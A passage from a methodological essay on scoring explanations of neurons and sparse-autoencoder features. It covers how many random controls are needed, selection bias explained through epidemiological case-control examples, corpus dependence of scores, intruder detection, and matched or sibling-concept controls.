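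Balanced accuracy does fall slightly, and a researcher with perfect labels for a whole corpus could detect the difference. But the 0.001 threshold is not the only reason the measure fails. In a test with 50 controls, one false positive changes balanced accuracy by 0.01, which is 200 times the size of that fall. A larger random sample would make the estimate more precise, but the difference to detect would be just as small.

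The five passing scores can also be misleading in some samples. They passed on whole datasets, where the concept was as rare as it really is. In the running example, the F1-score is 0.018 over the whole corpus but 0.94 in a sample of 100 cases and 100 random controls. Replacing AUROC with F1 therefore helps very little if the researcher keeps the balanced sample without reweighting it.

Real explanations that are too broad don't add inputs at random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test on one vision model with real categories. For each neuron, they used the next broader category in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Correlation over all inputs detected the broader category for 99.6% of neurons, top-and-random correlation for 70% and AUROC for 52%. AUROC had detected random extra labels for only 17% of the same neurons, perhaps because a real category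 often more than doubles the number of images that fit. Still, the measures that had failed with random labels mostly failed again. This is expected if the controls are random and the labels correct, because the result then depends on how many extra inputs fit the explanation, not on how closely they resemble the concept.

In a separate experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose meaning is known, such as the neurons in the last layer of an image classifier, each of which stands for one class. They scored more than a million pairs of neurons and explanations, most of them wrong, and measured how consistently each scoring method ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. A perfect ranking gets 1 and guessing gets about 0. Correlation over all inputs scored highest, at 0.877, while top-and-random correlation got 0.661. Recall alone got 0.672, so the random half of the top-and-random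 sample evidently contributed very little.

Sample size may explain some of the difference between 0.877 and 0.661, because top-and-random correlation used 50 inputs and plain correlation used all of them. Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that hidden neurons may differ from last-layer ones, and that passing their two tests doesn't prove a score is reliable. Cosine similarity passed both, but its ranking of known neurons in one model got much worse when they added 1 to every activation, which doesn't change what the neurons respond to.

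### How many random controls are enough

In the running example, a false-positive rate of 1% means 9,999 wrong predictions across the corpus. Yet 50 random controls have a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of including none of them. With five controls, the number in the Neuronpedia runs that Chen examined, the chance of including none rises to 95%. A researcher needs 299 controls for a 95% chance of finding at least one false positive.

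Finding no false positives among random controls sets an upper limit on the false-positive rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no false positives among *n* controls is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A researcher who finds no false positives among 50 controls can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 6%. In a corpus of 1,000,000 contexts, a rate just under that limit would still produce almost 60,000 false positives.

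Suppose she wants to show that precision is above one half, meaning that the neuron fires on most of the contexts that fit the explanation. With 90 true positives, she can have fewer than 90 false positives among the 999,900 silent contexts, a rate below 0.00009. By the rule of three, she needs about 33,000 random controls without a single false positive to show this. If she finds one, she needs about 53,000 controls in total.

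For a rare unit, the number of error-free controls required to show that precision is above *P* is approximately

*n* ≈ 3*P* / ((1 − *P*) × recall × base rate)

In the running example, showing that precision is above 90% would take about 300,000 controls. But for a unit that fires on 1% of contexts, 330 controls would be enough to show that precision is above one half. Random controls are therefore reasonable for common units, but most SAE features are rare by design.

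Good explanations can also fail such a test. If an explanation's true precision is 90%, only ten contexts fit it but leave the neuron silent, yet a sample of 33,000 contexts still has a 28% chance of including at least one.

Labelling errors also limit the usefulness of random controls. A scorer that wrongly accepts one unrelated context in 1,000 would produce about 33 false positives among 33,000 controls, even if the explanation were perfect. Adding controls does not help, because the number of errors grows in proportion to the number of controls.

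### Unbiased estimates and reweighted samples

A random sample of controls gives an unbiased estimate of the false-positive rate. If the true rate is 1%, samples of 50 random controls give an estimate of 0% in 60% of cases, 2% in 31%, and 4% or more in 9%, which average to 1%. Because the base rate is known, researchers can use the false-positive rate to calculate precision.

A random sample can also turn up false positives that nobody thought of. A researcher choosing controls by hand for "days of the week" might think of timetables and forget about Black Friday sales. In a random sample, each kind of false positive appears about as often as it does in the corpus, so a large enough sample shows which mistakes matter most when the explanation is used on that corpus.

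Researchers can reasonably include far more activating inputs than a random draw would supply. Oikarinen and colleagues note that such a sample can pass the extra-labels test if researchers weight the inputs to correct for how they were chosen. Reweighting removes the bias, but it can't add false positives that the sample missed. To get a steadier estimate from the same number of labels, researchers also have to choose the silent inputs more carefully.

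*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the published version of their crowd-sourcing study, does this for images. After a larger validation, it estimates that importance sampling reduces the number of images needed by a factor of 13 instead of the original 30, and that the raters' error rate is 23% instead of 13%. At the higher error rate, using a single rater would reduce the running example's expected odds ratio to about 8 instead of 24.

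The published method chooses 80% of its images, on average, by importance, using SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to predict the concept. It draws the other 20% uniformly at random, so every image has at least a fifth of the chance it would have in a uniform draw, and no image gets a weight above 5. The random images give only limited protection against SigLIP's mistakes, because a sample of 180 contains about 36 of them. If SigLIP fails to recognise the concept in a group of images that do not activate the neuron, the full sample is little more likely to include any of that group than 36 random images would be.

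Because raters make mistakes, the researchers ask several people about each image and use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that the concept is present. In one version, they assume before seeing any ratings that 5% of images contain the concept. If each rater is wrong 23% of the time and two of three say yes, the probability is only 15%, although a majority vote would count the concept as present. If all three say yes, the probability is 66%.

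Together, the two methods reduced the number of ratings needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 40. In a simulation, using the ratings better but drawing the images uniformly required 25 times as many ratings as combining both methods. Most of the reduction therefore depended on choosing the images well.

The researchers then scored five explanation methods on 100 neurons from each of two vision models, with 180 images per neuron and three raters per image. The study cost $2,160, compared with an estimated $90,000 for uniform sampling and majority voting. The best method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of only about 0.2. *Beyond Top Activations* describes it as the only one of the five designed to explain the whole range of activations. Two newer methods that use large language models did no better than simpler ones, which the researchers attribute partly to a focus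 on the strongest activations. SigLIP may have widened Linear Explanations' lead, since it supplied the labels that method learned from and its predictions also entered the final scores.

### Intruder detection

A low score can mean that the unit has no clear pattern or that the explainer failed to describe it. To separate these two cases, Paulo and Belrose (2025) leave out the explanation in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They show a person or a language model five short excerpts, four that activate a feature and one "intruder" that does not, and ask which is the intruder. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

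All four activating excerpts come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so the test covers weak activations as well as strong ones. The activating tokens are marked, and a similar number of random tokens are marked in the intruder. Paulo and Belrose draw the intruder from text that activates other features, but their SAEs allow 32 features to be active on every token, so this hardly narrows the choice and the intruder is close to a random control.

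Paulo and Belrose did the human part of the test themselves, on 56 features from SAEs trained on a small language model. They were right 65% of the time overall and 78% on the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores put the features in much the same order (rank correlation 0.85), although its accuracy was generally lower. A method that needs less compute, which measures how close the excerpts' embeddings are in a small text-embedding model, agreed much less with the human results.

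Intruder detection shows whether the activating excerpts have a recognisable pattern in common, but not the limits of that pattern. For the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", a reader will spot an intruder about gardening whether they have noticed the whole pattern or only that the other four excerpts contain "stop". The marks might also reveal the intruder, as Chen found with fuzzing, because random marks can land on words that no sensible pattern would include.

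Paulo and Belrose also tried a harder kind of intruder, an excerpt that activates the same feature but at a different strength. When four excerpts came from the strongest tenth of activations and the intruder from the weakest, the language model Llama 3.1 70B identified the intruder 51% of the time. When they reversed this, it succeeded only about 13% of the time, worse than guessing. Accuracy was lower than with intruders that didn't activate the feature, but many combinations were far enough above chance that Paulo and Belrose concluded that most of the features are not simple on-off detectors of a single concept. The original test could not have shown this, because its four activating excerpts always had similar strengths and its intruder never activated the feature.

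## The source population and selection bias

Random controls are a fair sample only of the corpus they come from. A claim that a neuron fires only on X is therefore always about a particular corpus, whether or not the researcher names it. For example, Zhang and Wang's feature fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. In a corpus of philosophy papers, nearly all its activations would be on Socrates, so the explanation "mentions of Socrates" would have a recall close to 1. In a corpus of Californian newspapers, the same explanation would have a recall close to 0.

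An explanation's precision also depends on the corpus, since another corpus with the same activating contexts might have many more contexts that fit the explanation but don't activate the neuron, or none.

### The same unit on different datasets

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of an early language model. For each neuron they examined in BERT's last layer, they found the ten sentences in each dataset that activated it most strongly. Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in every dataset, but the meaning was different each time.

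| Dataset | Sentences that most strongly activate neuron 221 |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Passages from Wikipedia | Events, in sentences that begin with a date |
| Online novels | Someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Other neurons behaved the same way. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences but in only 4 of 29 random sets, so the patterns were mostly real. However, each neuron averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Random mixtures of neurons produced patterns about as often as single neurons did.

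Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons why a neuron in BERT can seem to encode different concepts in different datasets. First, sentences from the four datasets they used lie in different regions of BERT's activation space, so a simple classifier can tell which dataset a sentence came from. Second, nearby sentences in that space resemble each other, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction have something in common. Third, annotators differ in how readily they see patterns.

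The meaning of "strongly activating" also changed between datasets. The range of a neuron's ten highest activations in one dataset overlapped with the range in another in only 38% of comparisons. In the rest, the strongest sentence from one dataset activated the neuron less than the weakest of the top ten from the other. If the researchers had used one activation threshold for all the datasets, some of these top sentences might not have counted as cases.

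Some patterns held across datasets. The researchers divided each dataset into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. In any single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neurons and words, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, compared with about 0.5% expected if the datasets had nothing in common. BERT's neurons therefore have some meaning that carries over from one kind of text to another, but reading the ten top sentences from one dataset is a poor way to find it.

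Image models have the same problem. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, labelled 123 neurons of a scene classifier twice, once with each of two collections of annotated photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. The labelling method, NetDissect, gives each neuron the annotated concept that best matches its activations. The two labels were very different for 60 of the neurons. One neuron was labelled "pool-table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. In most cases, the label from one collection scored below NetDissect's usual cut-off on the other, which suggests that these neurons were not simply responding to both concepts.

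Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that explanations differ between image collections because the collections contain different things. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's, and an explanation of the classifier's "corn field" prediction included dogs when they used Pascal but not when they used ADE20k. They recommend using test images that resemble the network's training data. This is sensible for claims about how the network normally behaves, but a claim about unusual inputs needs a source population that contains them.

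### How far scores depend on the corpus and the examples

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measures how much the scores of SAE features change when researchers vary one part of the procedure at a time. It covers two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 features per experiment. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, it uses a purity score. The scorer marks which texts contain the concept, and purity measures how consistently those texts activate the feature more strongly than the others do.

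The experiments varied four things:

- the corpus: the Pile (a mixed collection on which the SAEs were trained), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub
- the draw: five random selections of ten activating texts from each feature's strongest 100
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording: the original explanation or one of three paraphrases

The table gives the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is the variance between features divided by the sum of the variances between and within features. It is 1 if every feature keeps the same score across conditions, and about 0 if a feature's score under one condition does not predict its score under another. The paper treats values below 0.5 as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero by chance. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

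| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Except for fuzzing, the scores hold up fairly well when only the wording changes, but they are much less reliable when the texts change. In all five draws, one Pythia feature got almost the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

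The rankings of features also changed. Two lists of ten features picked at random from 240 share 0.4 features on average. The top ten by simulation score overlapped slightly less than that between draws, and also between corpora, on both models. The top ten by detection score overlapped more between corpora, at four times the chance level on Pythia and nine times on Apertus. Between draws, their overlap was only twice the chance level on Pythia and no more than chance on Apertus.

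The design of the SAE mattered far less. The paper divides the variance in scores among the four choices above and the choice between three SAE designs. Design accounts for 3% or less in every case except detection on Apertus, for which the main text gives 11% and the appendix 15%. The corpus accounts for about half of the variance in detection, and the draw accounts for about half in simulation and over 60% in purity. The comparison is not quite even, because different SAEs have different features and the researchers could compare only their average scores. Still, a small difference in scores between two published SAEs could easily come from the texts used to score them.

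The coefficients may understate how reliable a more careful test would be. The average simulation score over all the Pythia features ranged from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another. If the draws were independent for each feature, averages over about 240 features should differ by only a few hundredths. The five averages were also in the same order on Apertus, with similar values. Within each draw, all features must therefore have had something in common, perhaps the same positions in their ranked lists. The coefficient for draws counts the resulting shift in scores as unreliability, although a shift shared by all features can't explain the changes in their ranking.

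Second, detection used only ten activating and ten silent texts. An explanation with a true detection score of 0.62 would get scores with a standard deviation of at least 0.07 in tests of that size. In the draw experiment on Pythia, the standard deviation across features was only 0.05 to 0.06, so the scores were unlikely to rank the features reliably.

Paulo and colleagues found that the corpus made little difference, with a median detection score of 0.74 on one corpus and 0.76 on another. This is compatible with the results in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, where average detection scores on Pythia also varied little across the four corpora, from 0.66 to 0.69, while the scores of individual features rose and fell.

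Some of the changes between corpora may be real differences in what activates a feature. One Pythia feature got explanations about bacteria, diseases and infections on the Pile, C4 and Wikipedia, and one about computer viruses on GitHub code. Its simulation score was at least 0.69 on all four, and each explanation may well be right for its own corpus. The differences between the Pile and C4 are harder to explain this way, since both are general collections of mostly web text. Yet the top ten features by simulation score overlapped no more than expected by chance between these two, which the paper attributes to noise in which texts each corpus happens to supply.

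The corpus experiment also generated a new explanation for each corpus, so it doesn't show how well an explanation from one corpus works on another. Testing this would show more directly whether the explanation holds generally.

The experiments also didn't vary the type of control. Detection always used non-activating texts picked at random, never more difficult ones, and changing the corpus changed only where these texts came from. The results therefore can't show whether the choice of controls matters more or less than the choice of corpus or explainer. The paper's closing checklist of what researchers should report includes how they selected the activating examples but not how they selected the controls.

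### Berkson's hospital patients and the coffee study

Averaging over more samples helps when scores vary from one sample to the next, but it does not reduce selection bias, the error that arises when inputs enter the sample in a way related to both the concept and the activation. Gustafson and McCandless (2010), in *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies*, warn that a case-control comparison goes wrong when the exposure, as well as the disease, affects who gets selected.

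Berkson described a form of this bias in 1946, according to *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge*. It affects studies that recruit only hospital patients. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* illustrates it with diabetes and gallbladder inflammation. Suppose 10% of a population of 100,000 have diabetes, 10% have gallbladder inflammation, and the two are unrelated. Independently of one another, diabetes sends 10% of those who have it to hospital, gallbladder inflammation sends 20% of those who have it, and other problems send 5% of the whole population.

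| | People in the population | Share with gallbladder inflammation | Hospital patients | Share with gallbladder inflammation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 10,000 | 10% | 1,621 | 19% |
| No diabetes | 90,000 | 10% | 6,210 | 35% |

The odds ratio between diabetes and gallbladder inflammation is 1 in the population but 0.45 in the hospital, where diabetes seems to protect people from the inflammation. Hospital patients without diabetes must have been admitted for some other reason, and gallbladder inflammation is a common one.

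The same thing can happen with neurons. Suppose a researcher builds a test set from every context that activates the neuron and every context that a keyword search for the concept finds. In the running example, the set contains the 100 activating contexts and the 9,999 silent ones that fit the explanation. The explanation fits 90% of the activating contexts and 100% of the silent ones, because a silent context could only enter the set by containing the concept. Balanced accuracy is 0.45, which is worse than guessing, compared with 0.945 in the whole corpus.

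Selection bias can also make an association look too strong. *Coffee and Cancer of the Pancreas* (MacMahon, Yen and colleagues, 1981) compared 367 patients with pancreatic cancer to 643 other patients of the same hospital doctors. It reported that, compared with people who drank no coffee, those who drank up to two cups a day had 1.8 times the risk of the cancer, and those who drank three or more had 2.7 times the risk. In these data, the odds ratio for drinking any coffee was 2.75.

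Doctors who treat pancreatic cancer often treat other digestive disorders too, and people with digestive disorders may avoid coffee. If so, the controls would have drunk less coffee than the population that produced the cases. According to Martin's teaching note *Example: Selection Bias*, the researchers excluded patients with diseases linked to smoking or alcohol from the controls, but patients with digestive disorders remained.

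In *Coffee and Pancreatic Cancer*, an Epi Monitor interview from that year, MacMahon accepted that such patients might be heavily represented among the controls and that excluding them lowered the relative risks. But he said the association remained, and argued that these patients might even be the better controls, since pancreatic cancer also begins with digestive symptoms. He had also asked about coffee drinking before the illness began. Later studies have mostly failed to confirm the association. La Vecchia, Ferraroni and colleagues (1989), in *Coffee Consumption and Digestive Tract Cancers*, avoided the problem by using 1,944 controls hospitalized for acute conditions outside the digestive tract.

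The size of the error depends on how far the controls differ from the source population. Wacholder, Chatterjee and Hartge (2002), in *Joint Effect of Genes and Environment Distorted by Selection Biases*, imagine a lung cancer study whose controls are patients with cardiovascular disease. If smoking triples the risk of cardiovascular disease, the odds of smoking are three times too high among the controls, and the odds ratio for lung cancer falls from 15 to 5. The coffee study had the opposite problem. The odds of drinking coffee among its controls would have to be 2.75 times too low to produce an odds ratio of 2.75 when the true value was 1.

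Even a seemingly reasonable entry requirement for controls can cause such an error. *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias* examined tears of the rotator cuff, a group of shoulder tendons. When the study required controls to have had a scan, the share of controls with type 1 diabetes rose well above that of the general population, and diabetes appeared to protect against tears.

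The equivalent for a neuron is a set of silent contexts in which the concept is rarer or more common than in silent contexts generally. If the odds of finding the concept among these controls are a third of what they should be, the running example's odds ratio rises from 891 to 2,673.

### Keeping only the strongest activations

Choosing cases by activation strength produces selection bias if the explanation fits strong activations better than weak ones, which is likely when the explainer was given only strong ones. Paulo and colleagues tested this on more than 500 features, using equal numbers of cases from each tenth of a feature's activations. Explanations based on the strongest examples were better at ruling out contexts that didn't activate the feature but missed more of those that did, especially those that activated it weakly.

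One feature fires on the word "buffer" and on similar words. The explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects, when it was given only the feature's strongest activations. Given a sample of all the activations, it also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy. The first explanation had a detection accuracy of 0.74 and the second 0.93. Testing only on the strongest activations would probably have hidden this difference. The usual top-and-random sampling has this weakness because it picks the test cases the same way it picks the explainer's examples.

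Showing the explainer weaker activations doesn't always help. For a feature related to food, the strongest examples led to an explanation that was 0.89 accurate, while a sample drawn from all activations led to a vague one about prepositions and articles that was 0.54 accurate. Researchers can still write the explanation from whichever examples work best and test it on the whole range of activations.

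Sampling equally from each tenth of the ranked activations represents the activating contexts fairly, since each tenth contains the same number of contexts. If the activations are instead divided into equal-width bands of strength, most may fall in the lowest band, so sampling equally from each band gives too much weight to strong activations unless the researchers correct for it.

The five draws in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* came from the 100 strongest activations of each feature. Scores changed greatly even within this narrow group, and the experiment did not cover weaker activations.

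### Dropping features that rarely fire

Researchers also select which features to score. Explaining a feature requires examples that activate it, so most pipelines leave out features that fire too rarely. This can bias the average score for an SAE, though not the score of any one explanation.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* sampled 2,000 features on Apertus to find enough active ones, but only 264 activated strongly enough on any of the four corpora. Requiring ten activating examples would have left 130. The corpus therefore affects which features researchers can score. The paper calls this effect "a small selection bias", but it has no scores for the missing features to show that the bias is small. For example, if half of the features remain, with an average detection score of 0.70, and the missing ones could score anywhere between 0.5 and 1, the average for all the features could be anywhere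 from 0.60 to 0.85.

A feature may be rare only in the corpus that the researchers used. Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens of web text through an SAE with 131,000 features, and 15% of the features never fired. On the Pile, which was closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. Lengthening the passages from 256 tokens to 1,024, the length used in training, reduced the share of features that never fired on the web text from 15% to 5%.

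A minimum number of activations can also make comparisons between SAEs unfair. On the same web text, about 30% of the features in a large SAE fired no more than 200 times, compared with about 10% in a smaller SAE for the same model. Requiring more than 200 activations would therefore discard three times as large a share of the larger SAE's features. This would make the larger SAE look better than it is if rare features are harder to explain, and worse if they are easier. Running more text through the model reduces the problem. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* used only 320,000 tokens from each corpus. Researchers can also report how many features they dropped and show scores separately for common and rare ones.

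### A corpus without the relevant inputs

The most serious omission from a corpus is an entire kind of input. Suppose the model in the running example also reads computer code, and a second collection of 1,000,000 code contexts includes 300 that activate the neuron. The explanation fits none of the code contexts. Across both collections, it fits 90 of the neuron's 400 activating contexts, so recall is 22.5% instead of 90%. The researcher couldn't discover this from the original corpus, however many cases and controls they took from it.

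Weighting can't correct the error either, because code had no chance of being selected. Gustafson and McCandless note that when investigators don't know how selection worked, they have to use sensitivity analysis, recalculating the result under a range of assumptions about the bias. For a neuron, it is usually easier to collect the missing texts and run them through the network.

For this reason, Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing explanations on several datasets. One useful way to do this is to write the explanation from one corpus and score it on another. If the score falls, the researcher can revise the explanation or limit her claim to the first corpus. She can't test every kind of text, so she also needs to say which kinds her claim covers.

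When she adds a new corpus, she should add both its activating and its silent contexts, so that cases and controls still come from the same source population. Suppose she adds only the 300 activating contexts from a code corpus and keeps her old controls, none of which is code. The explanation "computer code" would then fit 300 of her 400 cases and none of her controls, even if the neuron stays silent on almost all code.

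## Matched controls

A random control from the right corpus is usually about an unrelated topic, so it rarely helps a researcher choose between two explanations that both fit the cases. Epidemiologists make closer comparisons by matching, which means choosing controls that resemble the cases in specified ways. They might compare a 60-year-old woman who has lung cancer with one who doesn't. They can also match groups instead of individuals, so that the controls have the same mix of ages and sexes as the cases. Interpretability researchers usually call matched controls "hard negatives".

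### What matching is for

Epidemiologists match to deal with confounding and to get more information from a limited number of controls. The neuron that fires on French text can illustrate both. Suppose 20,000 of the 1,000,000 texts in a corpus are in French, and the neuron fires on half of these and on nothing else. Paris comes up in 10% of French texts and 1% of the others, and the mention itself has no effect on the neuron.

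| Controls | Cases that mention Paris | Controls that mention Paris | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random silent texts | 10% | 1.1% | 10 |
| Silent French texts | 10% | 10% | 1 |

With random controls, mentions of Paris seem strongly associated with firing. Matching on language removes the association. If the cases were in several languages, the researcher would also have to compare cases and controls within each language, because matching alone doesn't remove confounding.

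She could instead draw random controls, record their languages and adjust for language in the analysis. But on average only one in 100 random silent texts would be French, so her adjusted comparison would depend on about one control, whereas all 100 matched controls would be useful.

In tests of explanations, the main purpose of matching is to rule out rival explanations that fit the same activating inputs. A control that leaves the neuron silent can separate two explanations only if it fits one and not the other, and it then counts against the one it fits. For example, EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Every input that fits this description also fits a broader one, "the word 'stop'". A silent recipe that doesn't contain the word fits neither description, so it can't separate them. A silent context that mentions a bus stop fits only the broader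 description and so counts against it.

Paulo and colleagues point out that most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of their data. A random sample of contexts where a feature is inactive is therefore unlikely to include the token that the feature fires on, and can't show whether the feature responds to that token everywhere or only in certain contexts. They expect scores that rely too heavily on activating contexts to become less precise as SAEs grow and their features become rarer and more specific.

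### Ways to match

Each kind of matching holds something different constant, so each excludes a different rival.

| Controls | Usually chosen because | Rival it can exclude | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same token in another sense | The unit is silent | The unit responds to the token in any sense | River banks, for "financial institutions" |
| Same topic | The unit is silent | The unit responds to the topic | Timetables without day names, for "days of the week" |
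| Nearest neighbours in an embedding | The unit is silent | The unit responds to the general content of the text | Whatever silent texts the embedding model places closest to the cases |
| Inputs that activate a similar feature | The unit is silent | The explanation fits a whole family of features | Texts that activate another "plural nouns" feature |
| Sibling concepts | The concept is absent | The unit responds to a broader category | Corgis, for "golden retrievers" |
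| Minimal pairs | The concept is absent from one of the two inputs | The unit responds to something else in the input | The same sentence with and without a day name |

The reason for choosing a control determines which mistakes in an explanation it can reveal. If researchers choose controls because the neuron doesn't fire on them, those controls can show only that the explanation is too broad. Controls chosen because they lack the concept can show that it is too narrow, for example when a neuron explained as "golden retrievers" also fires on corgis.

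Matching on tokens takes little extra work because researchers already have the unit's activation on every token in the corpus. They can find the tokens on which it fires most often, then look for places where it doesn't fire on those same tokens. A simple way to match on topic is to take passages where the unit doesn't fire from the same documents as the cases, which also keeps the author and style the same.

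Delphi, the software library that Paulo and colleagues released, can find controls using an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. According to its documentation, delphi embeds the activating and non-activating examples and picks non-activating ones that are close in meaning to the activating ones. Researchers have to turn this on with a setting called "FAISS", named after the search tool that finds the similar examples. No one has to write a rule for each feature, so the method works for thousands of features at once.

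Choosing controls by embedding similarity has the drawback of leaving unspecified which properties the controls share with the original excerpts. An embedding summarises a whole excerpt, while a feature may fire because of one word in it. The nearest neighbours of excerpts containing "don't stop" may be about perseverance and not contain "stop" at all, in which case they don't test the rival explanation that the feature responds to the word "stop".

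Turning on this setting also changes the explanation, because delphi automatically switches to an explainer that sees both activating and non-activating examples (fifteen and five in the documentation's example). This is meant to make the explainer less likely to name something that the non-activating examples also contain. The change is sensible, but it means that a difference in scores between delphi's random and FAISS settings could come from the controls, the explanations or both. To isolate the effect of the controls, a researcher would have to score the same explanations against each kind of control.

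Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, also choose sentences that don't activate a feature for their similarity to sentences that do. They report that these matched sentences refute explanations more effectively and expose biases in existing methods, which tend to produce overly broad explanations.

Similar features can also supply controls. Paulo and colleagues suggested finding them by comparing decoder directions, since other researchers had found that many explanations did not distinguish between highly similar features. They used random controls for their own scores instead, but concluded that the choice of non-activating examples needed more work.

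In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalyses 722 features from two language models, which researchers had labelled by hand using only 235 different labels. They gave 101 features the label "plural nouns". According to their notes, some of these fire in algebra, some in scientific text and some in several languages. A good score for "plural nouns" on one of these features would not show that the label describes it any better than it describes the other 100.

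McCann proposes a score for how well an explanation distinguishes a feature from similar ones. For each feature, a program finds its neighbours, the other features that fire on the most similar sets of texts. It then pairs a text that activates the feature but not a given neighbour with a text that activates that neighbour but not the feature. Given the explanation, a language model rates how likely each text is to activate the feature. The score is the share of pairs in which the feature's own text gets the higher rating, so an explanation that is equally true of both features should get about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the test needs 32 pairs per feature. McCann did not try it with a language model.

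This score leaves out texts on which both features fire. If 80 of a feature's 100 activating contexts also activate a neighbour, the comparison with that neighbour covers only the other 20, which may not be typical. McCann also suggests a correction that takes less compute, dividing an explanation's detection score by the number of features that share its label. That seems wrong for an explanation of what activates a unit, because two features in different layers can fire on exactly the same texts and should then have the same explanation.

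The two inputs in a minimal pair differ only in the concept being tested, or as close to that as the researcher can manage. If a neuron fires on "The meeting is on Thursday" but not on "The meeting is on campus", the words the sentences share are not enough to activate it. However, the edit changes the word as well as the concept, so a single pair can't show whether the neuron responds to days of the week or only to "Thursday". The researcher would also need pairs with other days, and pairs that use "Thursday" in another sense, such as in the title of a novel.

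Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, use near-minimal pairs on features that seem to detect reasoning. To test whether these features instead respond to words that often appear in reasoning, they insert such words into text that contains no reasoning. If a feature then fires, the words alone are enough to activate it. They have a theoretical reason to suspect this, since training a sparse autoencoder to use few active features can favour simple cues that recur in the same form over behaviour as varied as reasoning.

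### Sibling concepts

In *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024) developed an early automatic method for choosing matched controls for neurons in image models. They use co-hyponyms, which are concepts in the same broader category, such as golden retrievers and Pembroke corgis, both breeds of dog.

The argument for using siblings as controls takes the example of a neuron that responds to golden retrievers but has the explanation "Pembroke corgi". If the controls are pictures of other animals, the neuron may well respond more to corgis than to any of them, in which case the wrong explanation gets a high score. If the controls include golden retrievers, the neuron responds more to them than to the corgis, and the score falls.

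The method has four steps:

1. A language model names a broader category for the concept and then lists five siblings within it.
2. For each sibling, it writes two pairs of captions. In each pair, one caption describes the concept without the sibling, and the other describes the sibling without the concept.
3. An image generator makes five pictures from each caption, which gives 50 pictures of the concept and 50 of its siblings.
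4. The score is the share of the 2,500 possible pairs of pictures in which the neuron's activation is higher for the picture of the concept.

One neuron in the image model CLIP had the explanation "NFL team merchandise". The explanation's siblings included tennis team merchandise, and its score was 0.984. This score is good evidence against the rival explanation "sports merchandise", at least for generated pictures and the five siblings the language model listed.

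Hoang and colleagues use a language model to list sibling concepts because WordNet has no entry for a concept like "red sedans". But the model makes two kinds of mistake. It may choose siblings from too broad a category, such as "cars" instead of "sedans of a particular colour", which would have led to blue sedans. The siblings are then too different from red sedans to rule out that the neuron responds to sedans of any colour. The model may also list a sibling that contains the concept. Asked for shapes other than lines, it may suggest rectangles, which are made of lines. A neuron that responds to lines should fire on rectangles, so the explanation's score falls even though the explanation is right. Hoang and colleagues reduce both kinds of mistake by giving the model worked examples.

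### Random and hard controls in eight language models

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* directly compares random and hard controls. It tested SAEs for eight language models, using up to 50 activating excerpts per feature and up to 50 controls of each kind. The hard controls were excerpts on which the feature was silent but another feature with a similar decoder direction fired. Two language models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, alternated as explainer and scorer. The table gives the mean AUROC for 100 randomly chosen features from an ordinary SAE for each model.

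| Model | Qwen explains: random controls | Qwen explains: hard controls | Mistral explains: random controls | Mistral explains: hard controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
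| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
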